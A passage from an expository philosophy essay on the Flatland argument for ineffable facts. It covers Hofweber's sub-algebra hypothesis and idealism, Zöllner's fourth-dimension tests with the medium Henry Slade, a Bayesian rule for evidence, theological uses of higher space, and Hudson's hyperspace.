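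If thinkers who could name only integers gained a name for ½, they could reach 1½ by adding 1, and ¼ by multiplying ½ by itself. They could go on to reach every fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, such as 5/8. But they would never reach ⅓, because adding, subtracting and multiplying such fractions always gives another fraction of the same kind. They would have many more numbers than before, but they would still be missing most fractions and would have no sign of it.

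The integers are a sub-algebra of the fractions because adding or multiplying integers always gives another integer. The sub-algebra hypothesis is that the facts humans can represent are a part of all the facts that is similarly closed under relations such as causing and explaining. On this view, if we can represent an event, we can also represent its cause, and if we can represent a fact, we can also represent its explanation. Our questions would then keep leading back to facts we can think about, even if ineffable facts were all around us.

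Hofweber adds that a closed system of concepts would be stable. A creature that kept meeting questions it could not answer would be under pressure to develop new concepts, as the second set of thinkers in the table would be if they tried to work out 4 − 7. Once its concepts formed a closed system, it would have little need to develop them further.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Hofweber deliberately leaves words like "some number" and "no number" out of the integers' language. With them, the integers could ask whether some number, multiplied by 2, gives 1. They would find none among themselves and would probably say no. But they could also suppose that there was such a number and work out its properties. Mathematicians did something similar when no known number multiplied by itself gave −1. They introduced a new number, *i*, and extended arithmetic to include it. Unlike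 the integers, humans can say "some" and "no", which gives us a way to look beyond a closed system.

It is also unclear whether our explanations form a closed system. If McGinn is right about consciousness, we can ask how the brain produces it but could never think the answer, so an ordinary question would lead us to an ineffable fact. McGinn's view is therefore hard to combine with the sub-algebra hypothesis. In any case, we may seem never to meet ineffable facts only because we don't recognize them when we do, just as the Idomenians did not recognize the effects of depth.

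### Humility about reality as a whole

If Hofweber is right, ineffable facts make no difference to ordinary inquiry. When we ask why a car won't start or what killed the dinosaurs, the answer is a fact we can represent, because whatever causes or explains a fact we can represent is also one we can represent. Our beliefs about such things can be true even if there are ineffable facts, just as 7 − 4 is 3 whether or not there are fractions.

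Limits on what we can conceive may mislead us when we ask questions about everything. Suppose integers could think, but could not conceive of anything except integers. If asked whether everything is an integer, they would say yes and be wrong. We can ask whether everything is material, or whether everything is in space and time, and we can state both possible answers, but we may find one compelling only because of what we are able to think about. Hofweber concludes that we should be humble about such claims, most of which belong to metaphysics and a few to science. He doesn't think we should stop asking these questions, and he leaves open how much less confident we should be.

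One might object that the same argument would require humility about anything we can't rule out, such as invisible people in the room. Hofweber replies that nobody has any reason to believe in the invisible people, whereas the comparison with simpler minds and the argument from coincidence are reasons to believe in ineffable facts. His case for humility is therefore only as strong as those reasons, since being unable to rule out ineffable facts is not enough.

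### The view that there are no ineffable facts

All this assumes that facts exist independently of us, so that we may be able to think some and not others. In the second half of his 2016 paper, Hofweber argues that this assumption may be false. Whether it is depends on what we are doing when we use a phrase such as "that grass is green".

On the usual view, which he calls externalism, the sentence "Ann said that grass is green" reports a relation between Ann and a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. The phrase "that grass is green" refers to the proposition much as "Ann" refers to Ann. On the other view, internalism, the phrase specifies what Ann said without referring to anything.

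Internalists have to explain why "Ann said that grass is green" implies that Ann said something, since this seems to require a thing that she said. Hofweber replies that if his daughter wants a unicorn, it follows that she wants something, although there are no unicorns. He thinks that words like "something" and "everything" have two uses. In one, they are about whatever objects exist. In the other, they only sum up the sentences we could put in their place. On this second use, "Ann said something" amounts to "Ann said that grass is green, or that snow is white, or …", and so on through every sentence of our language.

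If "every" works in the second way, the claim that humans can represent every fact amounts to an endless list of claims, such as that we can represent that grass is green and that we can represent that snow is white. Each of these facts is stated in our own language, so we can represent it. On this view, there are no ineffable facts.

The real numbers seem to be a counterexample. It is a fact about each real number that it is a real number, but most real numbers have no name, so we seem to have no sentences for most of these facts. Hofweber answers that the list should include sentences with gaps for objects, such as "*x* is a real number", where *x* can be any object. This one sentence covers every real number, named or not.

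If internalism is true, there could not be aliens who stand to us as we stand to a squirrel, because nobody could represent more facts than we can. Hofweber (2017) admits that it should seem somewhat absurd for human minds, which are complicated arrangements of molecules in a vast universe, to be central to reality in this way. He calls the position conceptual idealism, and it allows that there were electrons before there were people. Hofweber (2023), in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, says that our minds constrain the totality of facts but do not construct it, and that the totality of things is independent of us. For example, the range of things anyone could think or say about a tree depends on us, but whether the tree is there does not.

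### Replies to Hofweber's idealism

The obvious objection is that Hofweber's argument relies on a trick with words. He compares this to a man who claims to own everything but means only his own things by "everything". That man has narrowed the meaning of an ordinary word. Hofweber thinks he has not done so himself, because "every" just sums up our own sentences when we talk about facts.

A related question is whether there could be a meaningful inscription that we could never translate. Hofweber says that any marks we could never translate, even in principle, would have no content. He notes that this view is close to Davidson's, though he starts from how we talk about propositions and Davidson starts from a theory of meaning. One could also say that the aliens know more of something similar to truth, which we might call "truth\*". Hofweber replies that truth\* is not truth, so the aliens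 may be far ahead of us in many ways without knowing any facts that we cannot represent.

But the nine-year-olds could use the same argument. Their word "every" would sum up the sentences of their language, and they could prove that they can represent every fact. When the adults corrected the satellite clocks, the nine-year-olds could say that the adults merely knew some truths\*. But they would still be missing general relativity. Hofweber can answer that we, speaking our language, are right to say that the nine-year-olds miss some facts, and that the nine-year-olds' claim is about something slightly different. But the aliens, speaking their language, could say the same about us. Even if his account of the word "fact" is correct, it does not seem to put us in a better position than the nine-year-olds.

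John McDowell also thinks that reality is open to thought, but he rejects what he calls the "arrogant anthropomorphism" of supposing that our present concepts are enough to represent every fact. The history of science makes it natural to worry that they are not. People in 1600 had no concept of an electric field, yet internalists at the time could have given Hofweber's argument. Hofweber would have to say either that their language could already, in principle, express facts about electric fields, or that their word "every" did not cover such facts.

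According to Eklund's (2025) review of the 2023 book, Hofweber rests his idealism mainly on a linguistic argument and spends much of the book defending this way of arguing. In the 2016 paper, Hofweber says the choice between externalism and internalism is largely an empirical question about how people use phrases like "that grass is green". He thinks the evidence favors internalism, and so sides with idealism. If externalism is true, he thinks we should accept ineffable facts and the sub-algebra hypothesis.

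The Flatland argument depends less on this choice than Hofweber suggests. If internalism is true, step 5's claim that there may be *facts* we cannot conceive is false. But someone moved by Abbott's story could restate the worry without the word "fact". There may be beings who can predict and explain things that no human could ever learn to predict or explain, just as the adults can predict and explain things that the nine-year-olds cannot, and the grammar of "that" does not rule this out.

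## Using Flatland to argue for hidden worlds

Even if there may be something that no human can conceive, it doesn't follow that any particular hidden thing exists. Writers have often made this inference anyway, usually to argue for a fourth dimension of space and the beings who might live there. As a young man, for example, Kant wrote that if spaces with other numbers of dimensions are possible, God has very probably produced them somewhere, since God's works have all the variety they can have. He gets from the weak conclusion of the Flatland argument to the strong one only by relying on a belief about God. Kant also thought that such spaces would be separate worlds with no connection to ours, so nothing that happens here could be a sign of them.

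In *Transcendental Physics*, the Leipzig astronomer Johann Zöllner quotes Kant's remark with approval. But he adds that only observation can decide whether a fourth dimension exists, and he thought he had made such an observation in December 1877.

### A knot in a closed cord

If someone ties a knot in a cord and then joins the ends, no amount of pulling or twisting will get the knot out. Nor can anyone put a knot into a plain loop without cutting it. In four dimensions both are easy. If one strand of the cord crosses one unit above another, we can't ordinarily bring it underneath without passing it through the lower strand. With a fourth direction, we could push the middle of the upper strand one unit that way, lower it by two units, and bring it back. When it is level with the other strand, the two are one unit apart in the fourth direction, so they never touch. The simplest knot has three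 crossings. Switching one of them in this way turns the knot into a plain loop, and switching it back ties the knot again.

Zöllner used a two-dimensional analogy to argue that a four-dimensional being could tie knots in a cord whose ends he had sealed together. If a cord lies on a plane with a loop in it, a being confined to the plane can straighten it only by carrying one end all the way around. A being who can use the third dimension can flip the loop over.

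He tested this with Henry Slade, an American medium who specialized in spirit messages written on slates. In London the year before, the zoologist Ray Lankester had snatched a slate from Slade's hand before any spirit was supposed to have written on it and found the message already there. A magistrate sentenced Slade to three months of hard labor, but a higher court overturned the conviction because of a formal error.

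Zöllner and his colleague Wilhelm Weber, a distinguished physicist, prepared four loops of hemp cord, each with its ends knotted together and sealed to a piece of paper with wax. On the morning of December 17, Zöllner chose one, hung it around his neck, and sat down at a table with Slade. He kept the seal in view and pressed the cord to the table with his thumbs. The rest hung into his lap, where he could not see it. He had asked for one knot, and after a few minutes he found four in the cord.

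A conjuror could have swapped the loop for one that already had knots and a copy of the seal. He could also have worked an end loose from the wax, tied the knots and pushed the end back. Exposers of mediums later published methods for faking this effect. Nobody caught Slade using one that day, so nobody knows how he did it. But Zöllner's report leaves room for a trick, because he says that Slade's hands never changed position but also that Slade often touched his forehead with his left hand and complained of pain. Slade may also have prepared his cord before he knew how many knots Zöllner wanted.

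Zöllner also proposed better tests. He wanted Slade to link two unbroken rings, one of oak and one of alder, because a carver can cut linked rings from a single block but not from two different woods. Futility Closet's *Presto* (2013) describes how Zöllner strung two rings on a sealed loop of catgut on May 9, 1878, and sat with his hands on it until he smelled burning. The rings turned up around the leg of a table, still not linked. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Johann Karl Friedrich Zöllner*, Slade also failed to reverse the spiral of a snail shell, knot a seamless ring cut from a bladder, put a piece of candle inside a closed glass bulb, or turn one form of tartaric acid into its mirror image. A being that could move objects through a fourth dimension should have found all of these easy. The article says the feats Slade did perform, with knots in sealed cords, rings on a table leg and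 coins from sealed boxes, left room for trickery.

Zöllner reported that Weber, the mathematician Wilhelm Scheibner and Gustav Fechner, who had written about a fourth dimension three decades earlier, were convinced too. The philosopher George Fullerton interviewed them in 1886 for an American commission on spiritualism. According to the encyclopedia entry *Seybert Commission*, everyone he spoke to except Weber said that Zöllner's mental condition had not been normal. Fechner publicly objected that Fullerton had invented skeptical statements and attributed them to him. Slade still has defenders. Psi Encyclopedia's *Henry Slade* grants that he partly deserved his reputation as a trickster but notes reports of striking effects under good controls.

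### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation raises the probability of a hypothesis only if the observation is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds afterward = odds before × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of it if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose a Flatlander thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that a being from a third dimension has visited his house, so the odds are 1 to 999. Each row of the table starts from those odds, and the chances in the table are invented.

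| What he observes | Chance if there was a visitor | Chance if there was not | Probability of a visitor afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| He cannot picture a third dimension | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| A locked cupboard is empty | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1% |
| A letter F in a locked cupboard is now its own mirror image | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 99% |

The empty cupboard is ten times as likely if there was a visitor, which is not enough to make a visit probable. The reversed letter is a hundred thousand times as likely if there was one. The Flatlander's failure to picture a third dimension does not affect the probability of a visit, because he would fail whether or not anyone had come.

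A skilled conjuror is about as likely as a four-dimensional being to produce knots in a cord that hangs out of sight, so the knots do little to favor either explanation. But Slade's failure in all five harder tests favors the conjuror. A conjuror would fail all five almost every time. Even if a four-dimensional helper had only an even chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would fail all five only once in 32 attempts.

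Charles Carleton Massey, who translated Zöllner's book into English, explained Slade's failures by saying that his powers varied with his mental state and that of his visitors, so he could not produce results on demand. Massey had once written a made-up name on the hidden side of a slate and asked that person to communicate. He got a kind message signed with the name. He took this as a sign of Slade's honesty, since he believed in deceptive spirits. But if we should expect real spirits to produce successes, failures and messages from invented people, none of these results can be evidence for spirits.

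### Spirits in higher space

Some Victorian theologians saw a fourth dimension as a place for spirits. In the Gospel of John, the risen Jesus appears to his disciples in a closed room and invites Thomas to touch his wounds. According to Hildebrand's *Strange Forms* (2024), the critic David Friedrich Strauss argued in 1835 that this was contradictory, because a body solid enough to touch could not pass through walls. In 1893 the religious writer Arthur Willink answered that Jesus's body had been four-dimensional all along, and that after the resurrection the disciples gained the power to see into higher space.

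Willink's theory answers Strauss, since a solid body could enter a closed room through a fourth dimension without touching the walls. Strauss had shown only that the story conflicts with three-dimensional geometry. But someone who invented the story could easily have included both the solid body and the closed room, so their consistency is little evidence that it happened.

Abbott, himself a priest, rejected this use of the fourth dimension. When the Square first looks down into the houses of Flatland, he thinks he has become like a god, because the wise men of his country say that only God sees everything. The Sphere replies that every pickpocket and cutthroat in Spaceland can see as much, and asks whether this makes them more just or more loving. According to Banchoff, Abbott wrote the novel to ask what makes a being worthy of worship, and he answered that it was character rather than power.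 He believed in the divinity of Christ but not in miracles such as walking on water.

In *The Kernel and the Husk* (1886), Abbott considered whether spirits might be four-dimensional beings, "if such there were". He granted that such a being could enter a locked room and appear or vanish at will. But he thought we come closest to understanding spirits through faith, hope and love, which have nothing to do with the number of dimensions. He wrote that even if we could conceive of four-dimensional space, we would be no better morally or spiritually. So although his Square asserts that Spaceland has a fourth dimension, Abbott himself treated it as a supposition.

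Abbott returned to the subject in *The Spirit on the Waters* (1897). He wrote that the idea of four dimensions could widen our view of what might exist, but could not bring us directly closer to God, and neither could a journey to Mars. He held that words about God are true only by "correspondence", in the way that a blind man might think of sight as a long finger. The blind man is wrong about the facts, but his idea is right in proportion, since both a finger and an eye tell us where things are. Abbott's analogy is more modest than Willink's because it offers no mechanism, but it is also harder to check. A blind man can test his idea of sight by asking a sighted person to call out heads or tails, whereas Abbott says that nobody alive will attain the truth about God.

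### C. S. Lewis and the cube

In *Mere Christianity* (1952), the Christian writer C. S. Lewis uses flat creatures to defend the doctrine of the Trinity, that God is three persons and one being. He compares a person to a square and God to a cube, which is six squares and still one cube. A creature that knew only two dimensions could not properly imagine this, and would presumably think that six squares must be six separate things. Lewis says we likewise cannot fully conceive of a being that is three persons, though we can get a faint notion of it.

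The cube shows that a description can sound contradictory to someone who lacks a dimension and still be true. It shows less about the Trinity, because the squares are parts of the cube's surface and the traditional doctrine denies that the persons are parts of God. The analogy also gives no reason to prefer three persons to some other number. Eight cubes bound a hypercube, so someone could say in the same way that God is eight persons and one being. Banchoff, a Catholic mathematician, wrote a student paper on the fourth dimension and the Trinity, and he makes a more modest claim for it: "I didn't prove anything, but it allowed me to move on."

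Lewis did not base his belief on the cube. He thought the doctrine grew out of what the first Christians experienced, and that people making up a religion would have made up a simpler one. This last argument at least has the right form, since he thinks the doctrine's complexity is likelier if the doctrine is true. But a complicated doctrine can also result from centuries of dispute in which each side insists on keeping its own formula.

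His 1944 sermon "Transposition" deals with a different problem. Religious experiences often look like ordinary ones, so a skeptic may think they are nothing more. Lewis answers that this happens whenever something rich appears in a poorer medium. In a drawing, a triangle may have to stand for a long straight road. A flat creature living on the paper might hear of a solid world and ask to see some of it. If we pointed to the road, it would reply that this was only a triangle, and it would likewise see only flat shapes in everything else we showed it.

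Lewis concedes that the flat creature's conclusion is the only reasonable one on its evidence. If spiritual life looks from below exactly as natural life alone would, its ordinary appearance is no evidence for or against a spiritual world. A believer therefore needs some other source of knowledge. Lewis thinks that people with spiritual experience have one, as people who live in the solid world do when they look at drawings.

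### Miracles by way of a fourth dimension

Apologists still use *Flatland*. An article from the American organization Catholic Answers recommends it for readers who find miracles unintelligible. The article suggests that the waters of the Red Sea could have parted by moving into a fourth dimension and out again. It also suggests that the bread of the Eucharist could be Christ's body in many places if space were bent so that those places all met at one point in the fourth dimension, and that loaves could multiply if each had a slight thickness in the fourth dimension and someone sliced it in that direction.

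The loaves show why it helps to work out such a suggestion in detail. To turn five loaves into five thousand, someone would have to cut each loaf into a thousand slices along the fourth dimension. Each slice would look like a whole loaf. But if the bread had been spread evenly through its fourth-dimensional thickness, each slice would contain a thousandth of the loaf's flour, so the crowd would have no more to eat.

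The article calls these ideas speculative, notes that the Book of Exodus attributes the parting of the sea to wind, and warns readers not to think of heaven as merely a fourth physical dimension. An apologist can say only that if a human being can think of one way for something to happen, God must know at least that way. This answers the claim that miracles are impossible, but gives no reason to think that any have happened. A believer in Slade's spirits could use the same argument.

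### Hudson's hyperspace

The philosopher Hud Hudson makes the most careful case for a hidden dimension in *The Metaphysics of Hyperspace* (2005). "Hyperspace" means a physical space with at least one more dimension than the three we perceive. According to *Space*, Hudson also considers whether we might be four-dimensional ourselves. He treats hyperspace as a hypothesis worth believing if it solves problems, which is a better method than arguing from our inability to picture it.

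A fourth dimension of space would remove some of the mystery from Kant's puzzle of what makes a left hand different from a right hand, because a half-turn through it would make one match the other. But a philosopher could perhaps get the same benefit from a fourth dimension that is merely possible.

A larger reason comes from physics. Many physicists and philosophers think that life could not exist if certain constants of nature were slightly different. If there are very many universes with different constants, it is no surprise that some allow life. Hyperspace has room for any number of three-dimensional universes, as a stack has room for any number of sheets of paper. Hudson, a Christian, also gives religious reasons. For example, if God made many universes, the faults of ours are a poor guide to the value of the whole.

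The philosophers Ian Hacking and Roger White are among the critics of the general argument from constants to many universes. In 1987, Hacking compared it to walking into a room, seeing someone roll a double six, and inferring that they must have been rolling for a long time. The chance of at least one double six in 100 rolls is 94 percent, but the chance that the roll you see is a double six is 1 in 36, however many came before it. White argued in 2000 that, in the same way, other universes make it more likely that *some* universe allows life, but no more likely that this one does.

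Defenders of the argument reply that we could not have walked in on just any roll, since nobody exists in a universe without life. Suppose a man waits outside the room, and the players will call him in only when they roll a double six. The chance that they call him is about 3 percent if they roll once and 94 percent if they roll 100 times, so being called in is good evidence of many rolls. Philosophers still disagree about whether we could have existed in some other universe, and so about whether we are more like the man who walks in or the man who waits.

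Even if the defenders are right, the evidence favors many universes rather than hyperspace in particular. Other universes might be distant regions of our own three-dimensional space, or might have no spatial connection with us. To support hyperspace, Hudson needs evidence that we would be more likely to find if the universes lie side by side in a fourth dimension than if they don't. Physical tests for extra dimensions could provide it only if something passes between our space and the rest of hyperspace.

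The story of Fred the tile in *Space* raises a related difficulty. The investigators who dismissed his trip over the wall were reasonable but wrong. They could have been just as reasonable in rejecting a false view with the same support, such as the belief that Fred had dissolved and re-formed on the other side.

### Applying the rule to step 5

Step 3 of the Flatland argument is that nothing in the beings' experience would show them that anything was missing. If this is true of us, our experience is just as likely whether or not reality has a hidden feature. By the rule for odds, our experience then doesn't change the probability that there is one. So anyone who relies on step 3 can reach the weak conclusion, but needs support for the strong one that doesn't come from experiencing the hidden feature. The argument from simpler minds is an attempt to provide this support, because we can observe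 animals' limits.

If step 3 is false, a search that could detect the hidden thing can raise or lower the odds that it exists. Suppose someone thinks a certain kind of hidden dimension has a 50 percent chance of existing, and that an experiment would have a 30 percent chance of detecting it if it did. A clear detection might settle the matter. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the dimension exists falls to about 41 percent.

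A particular doctrine about what is hidden is less likely to be true than the claim that something is hidden. Someone might be 60 percent sure that reality has some feature beyond human thought, perhaps because of the squirrel and the rat. If there were 100 incompatible accounts of that feature, their average probability could be no more than 0.6 percent. Some may deserve a much higher probability than others, but only because of evidence for those accounts, such as a reversed snail shell.

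Step 5 also doesn't match what people have used it to defend. It concerns features that we cannot conceive at all. Four-dimensional visitors, stacked universes and loaves with an extra thickness are hard to picture, but anyone can understand a description of them and work out some of what would follow. If there are features beyond all human concepts, any doctrine meant to describe them must be describing something else, unless its words are true only in Abbott's sense of correspondence.
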